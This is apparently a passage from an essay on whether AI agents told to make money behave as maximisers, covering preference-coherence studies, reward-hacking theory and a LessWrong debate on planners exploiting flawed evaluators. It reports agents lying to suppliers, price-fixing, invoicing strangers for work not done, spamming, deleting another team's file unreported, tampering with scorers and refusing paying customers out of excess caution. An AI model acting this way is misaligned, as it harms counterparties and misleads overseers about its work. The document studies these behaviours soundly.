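The fit improved as models became more capable. In the largest models, preferences were circular in fewer than 1 per cent of randomly sampled triples, compared with the 25 per cent expected if the choices were random. The utilities of gambles, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, moved closer to the probability-weighted average. In answer to open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their top-scoring option more than 60 per cent of the time. Larger models also gave lower ratings to futures in which their strongest preferences had reversed. This result is expected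 under the persistence argument, but Mazeika and colleagues point out that it doesn't show that the models resist such changes.

One of their experiments offered a choice between $1,000 now and a different sum in 1 to 60 months. GPT-4o's answers closely fitted a hyperbolic curve, in which a payment n months away loses value in proportion to 1 ÷ (1 + kn). People discount the future in a similar way, and it can make them inconsistent. Let k be 0.2, and compare $1,000 in 12 months with $1,100 in 13 months:

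1,000 ÷ 3.4 ≈ 294 and 1,100 ÷ 3.6 ≈ 306

The later payment looks better at first. A year on, the choice is between $1,000 at once and a later payment worth 1,100 ÷ 1.2 ≈ $917, so the earlier one looks better. An AI that applied this curve afresh each month would pay a small fee to switch to the later payment and another to switch back. A neat curve for money can therefore describe an agent that someone could exploit to collect fees. The experiment measured delays only from the present, so it didn't test whether GPT-4o would reverse its preference.

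A model also faces no consequences when it chooses between imaginary outcomes. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, had 20 models choose between two tasks and then start work on the one they chose. When the tasks were questions to answer, more capable models had fewer circular preferences, with a correlation of −0.67, or −0.60 after excluding models that strongly favoured options in a certain position. For tasks from various occupations, the same exclusion left a correlation of only −0.25 among 13 models, which could easily be due to chance.

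A maximiser should also work harder for something it values more. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted utilities to the choices of seven models, and these predicted 94.4 per cent of choices left out of the fitting. They then gave the models writing and translation tasks, and promised that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the work won a competition. Blind judges preferred the work done for a high-utility outcome 51.2 per cent of the time, about what chance would give. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable improvement. The models could have done better, because the work they did after being urged to try hard won 76.8 per cent of comparisons. The negative result isn't decisive, since a maximiser that didn't believe in the sponsor would have had no reason to try harder, but it comes from the most direct test of whether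 the fitted utilities drive behaviour.

Other researchers doubt that the preferences are so consistent. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, rewrote 100 of the original outcomes in seven versions, from least to most attractive, and compared every version with the same 30 alternatives. A consistent model should choose an outcome at least as often when it is made more attractive. GPT-5.4 met this standard across all seven versions in 41.3 per cent of cases, or 58.6 per cent when it could reason before answering. The smaller GPT-5.4-Mini did better, with 54.1 and 74.3 per cent. The test is strict, since even one small drop in how often a model chooses an improved outcome counts as a failure, but the results give little support to the idea that consistency simply grows with scale.

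Models' estimates about money are also inconsistent. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, had six models estimate how much a described customer would pay for flights, apartments and hotel rooms. Suppose a model estimates $200 for one room and $260 for another, and both cost $150. It should then estimate that the price of the second room could rise by $60 before the customer stopped preferring it. The two kinds of estimate often disagreed by large amounts, even after averaging over repeated questions. Because the models were judging a customer's preferences, the results don't reveal the models' own. But they suggest that a business AI relying on such estimates could misprice things in ways a competitor might exploit.

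Bales's board may describe a language model better than a single agent does. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) questioned seven open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. In a dilemma about a runaway car, one model would sacrifice a male athlete before a male executive and the executive before an old woman, but the old woman before the athlete. Across the study, random noise around a single ordering couldn't explain the inconsistencies. A mixture, in which the model draws one of several consistent orderings for each answer, often explained them better. If a model drew the three directors' rankings equally often, it would choose X over Y, Y over Z, and Z over X, each two-thirds of the time.

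However, several orderings don't necessarily mean several sets of values. Describing some models' answers about which of two cities has more people also took three or more orderings, although only one order is correct. One ordering was enough to describe Gemma 4 31B's choices about the runaway car. Chawla and colleagues claim only that the models behave as if they had separate orderings, not that they found such orderings inside the models.

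### A part-time maximiser

The persistence argument works without much of expected utility theory. It requires an agent that predicts the effects of its actions, judges changes to itself by what it wants now, and wants more dollars. An AI could meet those conditions and still have incomplete or occasionally circular preferences. If it also cared about obeying the law, then by the same argument it would try to preserve both goals, making money and obeying the law, and its makers would have less reason to worry about its persistence.

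An AI that maximises dollars only some of the time is harder to predict. Suppose it counts dollars in nine decisions out of ten and follows a different ordering in the tenth. At each decision, whichever ordering is in charge has a 1 per cent chance of finding a way to make itself permanent. The probability that dollars win is

0.009 ÷ (0.009 + 0.001) = 0.9

Now suppose the AI counts dollars only while trading, when it cannot access its own code, and follows the other ordering whenever it can. It still counts dollars nine times out of ten, but the probability that dollars win is zero. An observer who measured only how often the AI behaved like a maximiser would miss the difference.

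A language model may have an even more temporary goal. If its owner tells it to make money, it might pursue dollars resourcefully until the task ends, then pursue something else for the next user. The persistence argument could apply throughout the first task, including to any attempt by the model to prolong it, without implying that the model still has that goal afterwards.

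## How much error in the concept a maximiser would exploit

Even an AI that pursues dollars for a single afternoon needs a concept of a dollar, and a concept learned from examples will probably be wrong in some cases. Suppose the AI's concept is right about wages, sales and loans, but also counts a good counterfeit note as a dollar. People get by with similarly imperfect concepts. Whether a maximiser could too depends on how the errors in its concept are spread across the plans it considers.

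Let U(p) be the number of dollars that plan p would really bring in, and let Û(p) be the score the AI gives it. If no score is wrong by more than ε, then

U(chosen) ≥ Û(chosen) − ε ≥ Û(best) − ε ≥ U(best) − 2ε

The middle step holds because the AI chose the plan with the highest score. So if the AI's scores are never off by more than $10,000, the plan it chooses is worth at most $20,000 less than the best one.

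A concept can also be exactly right about nearly every plan and badly wrong about a few. If one plan in a million prints worthless notes and the AI scores it at $1 billion, an AI that compares all million plans will probably choose that one and earn nothing.

### The counterfeiting plan

In a LessWrong discussion, someone asked why an AI's safety must withstand an adversary when nobody is attacking it. The commenter DaemonicSigil answered that the agent's own planning would act as the adversary. Many agents have an evaluator, which scores predicted outcomes, and a planner, which searches for actions that lead to high scores. If the evaluator gives a very high score to some bad outcome, the planner will tend to find actions that lead to it, even if the agent has no ill will.

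Another commenter, cfoster0, replied that trying to make a million dollars is very different from trying to convince yourself that you have. DaemonicSigil agreed, and didn't expect most agents to tamper with their own minds. But an agent can counterfeit money without deceiving itself. If its evaluator rates fake notes above real ones, it would be "perfectly satisfied with itself" for printing them, and only its trainers would be disappointed. The same is true of Shulman's AI with the oil bank.

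DaemonicSigil seems right about this. The better argument on cfoster0's side is that the agent would have little reason to pursue counterfeiting. Training rewarded the planner for steps that led to real money, such as finding customers, and counterfeiting takes different steps. The agent would choose counterfeiting only if its planner understood fake notes well enough to make them while its evaluator failed to distinguish them from real ones. It would also have to come up with that plan before settling on an honest one.

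DaemonicSigil thought a capable agent could easily meet these conditions. Nikola Tesla thought of a three-phase motor without ever having seen one, and an AI that can plan to open a print shop can probably plan to print money. A capable agent would also compare several plans rather than just accept the first. Even an evaluator that has the information that a note is fake may have learned to ignore it, if that information never affected the right answer during training.

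### Two designs for an agent

The two commenters found that they were picturing different agents, so DaemonicSigil gave the designs names. "ThermodynamicBot" samples a whole history, meaning one possible course of events that includes its own action, and then takes that action. The probability of sampling history h is

P(h) = exp(U(h) ÷ T) ÷ Σₕ′ exp(U(h′) ÷ T)

Here U(h) is the agent's own score for the history, including any errors, and the sum covers every possible history h′. T is a small positive number called the temperature. Suppose an honest history scores 10 and a counterfeiting one scores 12. At a temperature of 2, the agent is about 2.7 times (e¹) as likely to sample the counterfeiting history as the honest one. At 0.2, it is about 22,000 times (e¹⁰) as likely. As T approaches zero, the agent becomes a strict maximiser.

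cfoster0 accepted that this agent would need an evaluator without exploitable errors, but doubted that anyone could build it, because it would have to score every history to calculate the sum. DaemonicSigil replied that shortcuts exist for world models with a simple enough structure.

Later work on language models supports both of them. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) point out that exact sampling from this formula is impractical, because the number of possible continuations of a text grows exponentially with its length. But they show that generating a random number of answers and keeping the one with the highest score gives almost the same distribution. If the scores are percentile ranks between 0 and 1, their formulas imply that a low temperature T requires generating about 1 ÷ T answers, or roughly 1,000 for a temperature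 of 0.001.

The other design, "PolicyGradientBot", is a single large network that turns observations directly into actions. Training strengthens whatever computations led to reward, and nothing in the design requires the agent to score every plan and take the best. DaemonicSigil thought this agent would be less prone to exploit an evaluator, though its training could still go wrong. DaemonicSigil also doubted that it could become very capable, because a reward at the end of a long task doesn't show which of the agent's many actions earned it.

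cfoster0 and DaemonicSigil disagreed most clearly about an intermediate design, in which one network, the actor, learns to act from the scores of another, the critic. cfoster0 argued that the actor doesn't look up the critic's scores when it acts, but follows habits that earned good scores in situations it has met, so an actor that never made counterfeit money in training would have no habit of seeking it. DaemonicSigil replied that the actor would still absorb many of the critic's mistakes. If the critic overvalued blue diamonds, the actor would probably learn to favour blue things in general, and if it later found a bucket of blue paint, it might paint its diamonds.

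A strict expected utility maximiser will exploit any error that makes a bad plan rank highest, but cfoster0 claims that capable AI systems won't be strict maximisers. Alex Turner, a researcher whom cfoster0 quoted, argued that considering every plan is wasteful, because the agent then has to protect its evaluator against the worst plans its own search can find. He thought a wise agent would not search large parts of the space of plans. DaemonicSigil objected that an agent that knew which parts to avoid would already have solved half the problem.

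The trading AI that moved into the rental business did something that had never earned it a reward. An agent that avoids counterfeiting only because it sticks to the kinds of plan that worked in training may miss the rental business too. The habits that protect it from errors in its concept of money would then weaken the argument that it will keep making money in unfamiliar futures. cfoster0 expects agents to avoid this problem by inventing new plans that still aim at real money.

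### Comparing 5 plans or 1,000

To explain why a flawed evaluator might be good enough, cfoster0 compared planning to choosing pictures of faces. A program that scores images on how face-like they are will give absurdly high scores to some patterns that aren't faces. Sampling from all possible images in proportion to exp(score) would produce those patterns. But if a generator trained on real photographs produces 10,000 images and the program picks the five with the highest scores, cfoster0 would bet that all five are still faces.

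DaemonicSigil agreed with the prediction but thought the number of images mattered. Choosing the best of 10,000 applies about 13 bits of selection, since 2¹³ is roughly 8,000. If getting a misleading image out of the generator takes 20 bits, 13 bits are fairly safe and 25 are not.

The same thing happens with plans. Suppose an AI has 1,000 candidate plans. Of these, 999 are honest and would bring in $1,000, $2,000 and so on up to $999,000, and the evaluator scores them all correctly. The last plan prints counterfeit notes and brings in nothing, but the evaluator scores it at $2 million. The AI picks n different plans at random and carries out the one with the highest score. It chooses counterfeiting whenever that plan is among the n, so the chance is n ÷ 1,000. Its average real earnings are

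(1 − n ÷ 1,000) × $1,000,000 × n ÷ (n + 1)

| Plans compared | Chance of counterfeiting | Average score of the chosen plan | Average real earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5% | $839,000 | $829,000 |
| 31 | 3.1% | $1,001,000 | $939,000 |
| 100 | 10% | $1,091,000 | $891,000 |
| 500 | 50% | $1,499,000 | $499,000 |
| 1,000 | 100% | $2,000,000 | $0 |

Comparing more plans helps up to about 31 plans. Beyond that, the extra risk of counterfeiting outweighs the gain from finding better honest plans. The AI's own scores keep rising, so the decline can't be detected from them.

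Training the planner on honest work makes it less likely to propose counterfeiting. If it still does so with probability q each time, the chance of at least one such proposal in n is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. With q at one in a million, that is 0.1 per cent for 1,000 proposals but 63 per cent for a million. So cfoster0's argument works well for an agent that considers a few plans, but less well if it considers a great many.

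Researchers have measured the same rise and fall in language models. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) had a small model write up to 512 answers to each question and used a reward model, a program trained to score answers, to choose one. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the accuracy of the chosen answers peaked at 79.3 per cent, then fell to 71.5 per cent with 512 candidates. On a harder set of reasoning tasks, it fell from 17.3 to 1.7 per cent. The answers all came from an ordinary generator, and choosing one of 512 amounts to only 9 bits of selection.

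Their remedy was to lower the scores of answers that looked unlike the model's typical ones, which resembles cfoster0's advice to stay close to what has worked. This raised accuracy on the mathematics problems to 81.1 per cent with 512 candidates. On the harder tasks, the penalty reached 11.0 per cent, while choosing by typicality alone reached 22.1 per cent, apparently because the reward model was so unreliable there that it was better to ignore it. A money-making AI could use a similar penalty, though it would also count against honest plans that were new.

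Khalaf and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of selection methods, true quality has at most one turning point as selection becomes stronger. An owner who could check some results independently could therefore look for the peak and stop there. But the check has to be reliable, and the peak might move as the economy changes.

Experiments with images partly support the comparison with faces. Ma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps*, used classifiers to select images from a generator. More selection improved a standard measure of how recognisable the images were but made them much less varied. Ma and colleagues call this "verifier hacking". In an example from *Flash-BoN* (2026), the image with by far the highest score contains a banana that violates the prompt.

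A good generator rarely produces meaningless patterns, but it does produce bananas. Counterfeiting is closer to the banana case, because people do it and write about it. A planner built from a language model would have been trained on text about counterfeiting, so its q may not be very small.

Sampling is also a slow way to find an evaluator's mistakes. Some image systems instead adjust an image step by step in whatever direction raises a classifier's score. *Inference-time Scaling of Diffusion Models through Classical Search* (2025) describes misleading images as a major challenge for this method, and reports better results from using one classifier to adjust the images and another to select among them. A money-making AI could similarly use two evaluators, but this would help only if they didn't make the same mistakes about money.

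### When no policy can game the proxy

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) works out when it is possible to find a proxy, a measurable stand-in for a goal such as real dollars, that no amount of search could exploit. The paper calls a proxy "hackable" if there are two policies, or complete rules for how an agent acts, that the proxy and the true goal rank in opposite orders.

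Their example is a robot whose owner cares equally about having three rooms cleaned. If the robot is rewarded only for cleaning the attic and the bedroom, the proxy is safe in this sense, because it never ranks a worse result strictly above a better one. If the robot is rewarded only for cleaning the attic, it prefers cleaning the attic to cleaning the other two rooms, so the proxy is hackable.

The requirement becomes much stricter once an agent can choose at random. For example, if plans A, B and C would earn $10 million, $5 million and nothing, a proxy that scores them at 10, 9 and 0 ranks all three correctly. But a gamble with a 60 per cent chance of A and a 40 per cent chance of C has expected earnings of $6 million, more than B, while its expected proxy score is only 6, below B's 9. A proxy ranks every gamble correctly only if it equals the true measure, apart from a positive scaling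 factor and an added constant.

Skalse and colleagues prove a similar result for any set of policies that includes every small variation on some policy. The only unhackable proxies either rate all the policies equally or rank them exactly as the true goal does. This holds even if we consider only nearly optimal policies. If the agent has a finite list of policies, other unhackable proxies exist, subject to a minor condition that *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) later added.

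These results show that an imperfect concept of money can't be safe against every possible search. They don't establish whether an agent would find the error or how much it would lose. Skalse and colleagues warn that "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking", and in the example with the gamble, the proxy costs the agent only $1 million.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* extends the theory to errors in an agent's predictions. An AI could have a perfect concept of a dollar and still choose a worse policy because its world model wrongly predicts that the policy will make more money. These errors are also essentially unavoidable when the set of policies is large, and they can remain even when the set is finite. But the paper finds a limit on how far ahead an agent can plan while keeping the harm within a chosen tolerance.

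*Correlated Proxies* (2024) sets a more practical standard, requiring only that the proxy and the true goal be correlated when an agent behaves in some ordinary way. Reward hacking then means that optimising the proxy gives a worse result than the ordinary behaviour. In the example with 1,000 plans, picking a plan at random earns $499,500 on average. By this definition, the AI is reward hacking once it compares 500 plans or more. The definition fits cfoster0's view that a concept can be good enough for normal use without being perfect.

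However, good results from a weak agent may not carry over to a stronger one. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) tested nine flawed proxies in simulated environments. With five of them, agents ended up doing badly by the true measure, and with four, their behaviour changed suddenly as they became more capable.

### When money is only a means

An AI might know exactly what a dollar is and still disappoint its owners, because most people want money for what it buys. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study a model with three states. The agent gets no reward in the "common state", where it usually has to wait a long time. It then passes through an "instrumental goal", with a reward of −1, to a "terminal goal", with a large reward, M, before returning to the common state. It can also choose to stay at the instrumental goal forever.

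Suppose a charity uses an AI to open clinics. Each month, it has a 1 per cent chance of finding a suitable site. Once it finds one, it spends a month raising money, which uses staff time worth 1, and a month opening the clinic, which is worth 100. The cycle takes an average of 102 months. Now suppose the AI's reward function mistakenly gives 5 for a month of raising money.

| What the AI does | True reward per month | Mistaken reward per month |
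|---|---|---|
| Raises money, then opens the clinic | 99 ÷ 102 ≈ 0.97 | 105 ÷ 102 ≈ 1.03 |
| Raises money for ever | −1 | 5 |

The AI raises money for ever and never opens a clinic, which is the worst possible result. A much smaller mistake would be enough. If p is the monthly chance of finding a site, the AI prefers to go on raising money once the mistaken reward for doing so exceeds

M × p ÷ (1 + p)

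In this case the error is about 0.99. That is less than 1 per cent of the 100 that a clinic is worth, but more than the 0.97 a month that the AI could earn by doing its job. The earlier limit of 2ε therefore gives no protection.

Marklund and colleagues prove a general version for their three-state model, using reward functions that mix each state's true reward with its value, meaning the future reward it leads to. However small the share of value in the mixture, the agent will stay at the instrumental goal for ever if M is large enough and the wait is long enough.

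Such mixtures can arise when an AI learns its goal from people's choices. Someone may choose to raise money to build a clinic, but a common learning method assumes that they like raising money for its own sake. Marklund and colleagues show that when people compare single steps with the consequences in mind, this method can learn the value of each state instead of its reward. They also describe an agent that learned a reward function from human feedback on the video game Montezuma's Revenge. The agent had to climb a ladder on its way to a key, but it stayed on the top rung indefinitely.

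Their theorem covers only the three-state model, but they expect similar trouble wherever the real goal can't easily be reached often and a step towards it is valuable and easy to repeat but earns no reward in itself. Money fits the second condition well, since an AI can keep accumulating it indefinitely. Whether the goal can be reached often depends on what the money is for. If a charity could start a new clinic every time it finished the last one, p would be 1, and the AI would prefer to hoard money only if the mistaken reward exceeded 50.

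Better grounding would not fix this mistake, which is most extreme in an AI whose only goal is dollars. Designers can still encourage progress without rewarding hoarding by using a method that Ng, Harada and Russell described in 1999. In the simplest version, the charity's AI would gain 5 when it started raising money and lose 5 when it moved on. Continuing to raise money would then earn it nothing extra.

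### What would settle the dispute

The disagreement between DaemonicSigil and cfoster0 depends partly on how often a planner proposes plans that its evaluator overrates, and on whether this happens less often as the planner improves. It also depends on whether the agent only samples plans and scores them, or uses the scores to steer its search towards the evaluator's mistakes.

DaemonicSigil and cfoster0 also make different predictions about training. DaemonicSigil imagined an agent that finds a new error in its evaluator every 100 training steps, with each error taking about 50 steps to correct. In that scenario, the corrections change the evaluator but don't penalise the agent's tendency to look for tricks, so that tendency keeps earning rewards. cfoster0 expected honest habits to earn rewards far more often and gradually displace it. Researchers could test this by planting errors in an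 evaluator and tracking which tendency grows.

A more direct test would train agents to earn money in a simulated economy with no way to counterfeit, using an evaluator that can't tell fake notes from real ones. The researchers would then stop the training and add two opportunities, a printing press and an honest business unlike any the agents had seen. They could vary how many plans each agent compares, from five to several million. If agents used the press more often as they compared more plans, that would support DaemonicSigil. If they ignored both opportunities, they would just be repeating old habits. The best evidence for cfoster0 would be an agent that started the new business but didn't use the press, however many plans it compared.

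## What AI agents told to make money have done

Giving an existing AI some money and telling it to make more is simpler than training agents in an economy with a printing press, and several companies have done it. The agents are language models with tools, such as a browser, an email account or a bank card. The experiments show how systems that know a great deal about money behave when someone tells them to pursue it. They don't directly test the argument about maximisers, because developers trained the models for many purposes and the goal of making money comes from a few sentences of instruction.

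### A simulated year with a vending machine

In *Vending-Bench* (2025), Backlund and Petersson had language models operate a simulated vending machine. Each step was simple, but performance often got worse over a long run. Every model failed badly in some runs, and running out of memory didn't explain the failures.

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* makes the business harder and the goal clearer. A model starts with $500 and runs the business for one simulated year. It finds suppliers online, negotiates with them by email and moves stock from a storeroom to the machine. Some suppliers try to cheat it, deliveries arrive late and customers demand refunds. The machine costs $2 a day, and the run ends early if the model goes more than ten days in a row without paying. Its instructions are to maximise its profits and bank balance, and it is told that it will be "judged solely on your bank account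 balance" at the end of the year.

Maximising profit and maximising the final balance would lead to different choices in the last week. Suppose the model could spend $300 on drinks that would sell for $500 after the year ended. Buying them would be profitable, but it would lower the final balance by $300. However, the instructions also exclude unrealised profits, so a model that stopped ordering in the last week might only be following instructions.

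The simulation also has no equivalent of the printing press, since none of the tools that Andon Labs describes would let a model overwrite its balance. A high score is therefore good evidence that a model can make money in this setting, but it doesn't show whether the model values the simulated dollars, the score or following instructions.

On the September 2026 leaderboard, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra came first with an average of $15,515 over five runs, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 came second with $11,182. Andon Labs gives a spread of ±$1,074 for GPT-6 Astra and ±$2,094 for Claude Opus 5, so the same model's results can differ quite a bit between runs. The best models kept using their tools at a steady rate all year and were good at finding cheap supplies.

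They also saved money by lying. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning showed that it had made the number up. Claude Opus 5.5 once took about 21% off the prices it had paid and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged the lower prices. In another run, it told a second supplier that it was paying $1.00 for a soda when it was paying $1.35, and the second supplier matched the false price.

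Andon Labs also runs an "Arena", where several models operate vending machines at the same location and can email one another. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that in a game in the summer of 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price to its rivals and soon sold below it. Claude Opus 5 broke 11 agreements, according to *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026).

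| Model | Average balance when running alone | Conduct that Andon Labs reported |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers; kept goods it had not paid for |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its Arena games |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals; hid duplicate shipments; refused most refunds |
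| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers; refused refunds; rejected price-fixing about 30 times |

The money an agent saves by lying to a supplier stays in its account, so it isn't counterfeit utility. An agent that cared only about money would count those savings in full and lie whenever it expected to profit. The model with the highest balance didn't lie, so lying isn't necessary for a good result. Opus 5.5 doesn't look like a pure balance maximiser, because it turned down price-fixing about 30 times. Such an agent would have done that only if it had concluded each time that a cartel would lose it money. It seems more likely that the model's training discouraged cartels more strongly than inventing prices.

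The suppliers aren't real people, and a model that suspected this might lie to them the way a poker player bluffs. The balance would be the same whether or not the model believed they were real. *AutoVend* (2026), which describes a larger vending benchmark, says more generally that final results reveal little about why agents succeed or fail.

### An office shop

In 2025 the AI company Anthropic and Andon Labs had a Claude model, nicknamed Claudius, run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Willison's *Project Vend* quotes part of its instructions, which said that it owned a vending machine, that its task was to generate profits and that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below $0.

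The AI agent Claudius lost money. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that mischievous employees goaded it into selling goods, particularly tungsten cubes, at a substantial loss. In its review of the first phase, Anthropic wrote that it "would not hire Claudius".

Particle.news' *Anthropic Concludes Project Vend After Shopkeeping AI’s Operational Failures* reports that Claudius also invented an account on the payment service Venmo. The details looked like something a shopkeeper would write, but no payment sent to that account could reach the shop. This is a small, practical case of the grounding problem, and it arose in a model that could easily have explained what a payment is.

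At one point Claudius claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer. It may have been playing the part of a shop owner, and shop owners have bodies and clothes. The tungsten cubes fit better with a habit of giving users what they ask for. Profit isn't the model's main goal in either explanation, even though it was the stated task.

In the second phase, according to The Decoder, newer models made the business profitable, though people could still manipulate them and the agents were often too friendly. Anthropic says in a chart caption, reproduced in MarketNews' *Project Vend* (2026), that loss-making weeks largely disappeared as the phase went on. CalcSnippets' *Project Vend’s Phase Two* reports, citing Anthropic, that discounts fell by roughly 80 per cent after the company added a "CEO" layer to the system. Anthropic changed the models and the arrangements around them during the same period,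 so it is unclear from the profits whether the later models gave more weight to profit or just had fewer chances to give money away.

Reporters from the *Wall Street Journal* talked another AI vending machine into giving away its entire stock, and it went bankrupt, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). An agent that chose actions by how much money they would bring in might fall for a clever fraud, but it would have no reason to give away goods just because someone kept asking.

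### Real money and strangers

Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business* describes an agent that dealt with the general public rather than with office customers who knew about the experiment. The agent started with a working iPhone app, $350 and the instruction "Grow this business as much as possible, now." After 24 hours it had $250.50 left, five new users and no new revenue.

The company then gave seven models $300 and a computer each and told them to make as much money as possible. *7 AI models ran real businesses* (Bottleneck Labs, 2026) reports that they earned nothing in 72 hours. Qwen 3.8 sent so many emails that its providers blocked it. It then invoiced strangers for more than $12,000 of work it had not done, and Bottleneck Labs immediately voided the invoices. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 job seekers' email addresses and sent them spam. Almost every agent chose to sleep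 for most of the experiment, and Muse slept for more than 40 hours without a break.

The invoices may have been ordinary fraud in pursuit of money, since they could have brought in real dollars if anyone had paid them. But if the agent counted unpaid bills as income, it was faking success. We can't tell which from the total on the invoices. The sleeping is harder to reconcile with a maximiser. An agent trying to earn as much as it could in three days would keep looking for customers, unless it expected further effort to cost more than it brought in.

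For Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, three models each started five real businesses with $1,000 apiece. The agents could not approach strangers, and had to offer easy refunds, deliver within 24 hours and sell something that customers couldn't get by asking a chatbot (Faisal, 2026, *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*). The businesses opened on 30 November 2026. All 15 lost money, even without counting the cost of running the models.

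| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business | Smallest and largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 | $18 and $254 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 | $95 and $503 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 | $130 and $311 |

Astra came first without selling anything. Andon Labs commented that it won by "calculating that doing nothing was the most profitable strategy". The figures for Fable 5.2 make that strategy look sensible. Every sale came through online advertisements, and 1.7 per cent of the clicks on Fable's led to a purchase. Its average sale was $63.45, so the expected revenue from one click was

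0.017 × $63.45 ≈ $1.08

An agent that expected to pay more than this for a click would have maximised its expected dollars by not advertising. An agent that spent nothing would have beaten all three models.

However, Astra also passed up money. It interpreted the 24-hour rule so strictly that it turned away paying customers, and it refused to accept websites' terms of service on a business's behalf. Extreme caution about rules explains its result at least as well as calculating profit does. The ranking can't distinguish these explanations, because when trading loses money, an agent that avoids it out of caution does as well as one that avoids it because it expects a loss.

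The other two models differed in whether they would give false information to get past an obstacle. Neon twice entered invented birth dates on sign-up forms. Fable 5.2 refused to enter one, calling it a false statement about identity, although refusing could only make its task harder.

### Knowing what money is and pursuing it

Any of these models could explain why a shop that sells below cost will fail. Such explanations and predictions show what an agent knows about money, but its goals show in its choices. Zhou and Ackerman's finding that models didn't write better for outcomes they preferred is one sign that an agent's knowledge and goals can diverge. Researchers can look for other signs by creating situations where the intended goal is separated from the things that usually accompany it.

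In goal misgeneralisation, an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue the wrong thing. The standard example is the video game CoinRun, where Armstrong and colleagues' ordinary agent learned to go right instead of getting the coin. Di Langosco and colleagues had found the same failure earlier, in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). When they moved the coin away from the right-hand end of the level, their agent still competently reached the end but missed the coin.

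The score can hide this kind of failure. In the test by Armstrong and colleagues, the ordinary agent reached the moved coin slightly more often than an agent that just kept moving right. They thought this might be entirely because it avoided monsters and lava and got stuck less often. An agent can therefore get better at reaching coins without aiming at them any more than before. Likewise, a model's vending balance could rise from one version to the next without the model aiming at money any more than before.

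Di Langosco and colleagues found that the agent went for the coin more often when more of the training levels had the coin in a random place. In the replication in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), scattering the coins over the last fifth of each training level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. By analogy, designers who wanted an AI to pursue dollars would train it on cases where the balance was wrong, frozen or fake. But the CoinRun researchers knew which feature to vary, while designers preparing an AI for an unfamiliar future would have to guess.

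*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on whether cheating by language models carries over from one task to another. The experiments used six leading models and 20,111 agents in all. Cheating meant getting past an automated check without doing the task properly. Some agents first saw a teammate's cheat that the check had accepted, and others saw an empty record. All then got a new problem and a new, empty record. Of the agents that had seen the cheat, 70 per cent cheated on the new problem, compared with 32 per cent of the others.

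The CoinRun agent acquired its wrong goal over millions of training steps, whereas Vaid's agents changed their behaviour after reading a few messages. This presents designers with a different problem, because an AI that pursued real dollars when its owners tested it might start faking them after working alongside another AI that faked them.

### How often agents fake success

The security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, in December 2026. The tracker gives the broadest comparison of current models. It reports the share of runs in which each model cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios.

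| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, counts three kinds of behaviour as cheating: tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary that the agent should have respected. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of files. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report the deletion. This freed the space, as the task required, but in a way that no one who wanted tidier storage would have wanted.

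The estimates are rough. For Claude Opus 5.5, which also averaged 4.1 per cent, the margin of error runs from 1.2 to 7.8 per cent, so small differences between models may be due to chance. The difference between 0.8 and 62.8 per cent is far too large to be due to chance.

Opus 5.5 also invented prices in *Vending-Bench 2*, so a low cheating rate evidently doesn't guarantee honesty towards suppliers. Faking a completed task resembles counterfeiting money, because the owner gets nothing but a good report. Lying to a supplier is different, because it can make the owner richer. An owner who wanted an honest business would have to test for both.

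Other tests have found higher rates. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports cheating in every one of the institute's capability evaluations. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks. With ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5 per cent of the tasks but solved only 26.1 per cent without cheating. Counting passes alone would therefore have overestimated their ability by more than half.

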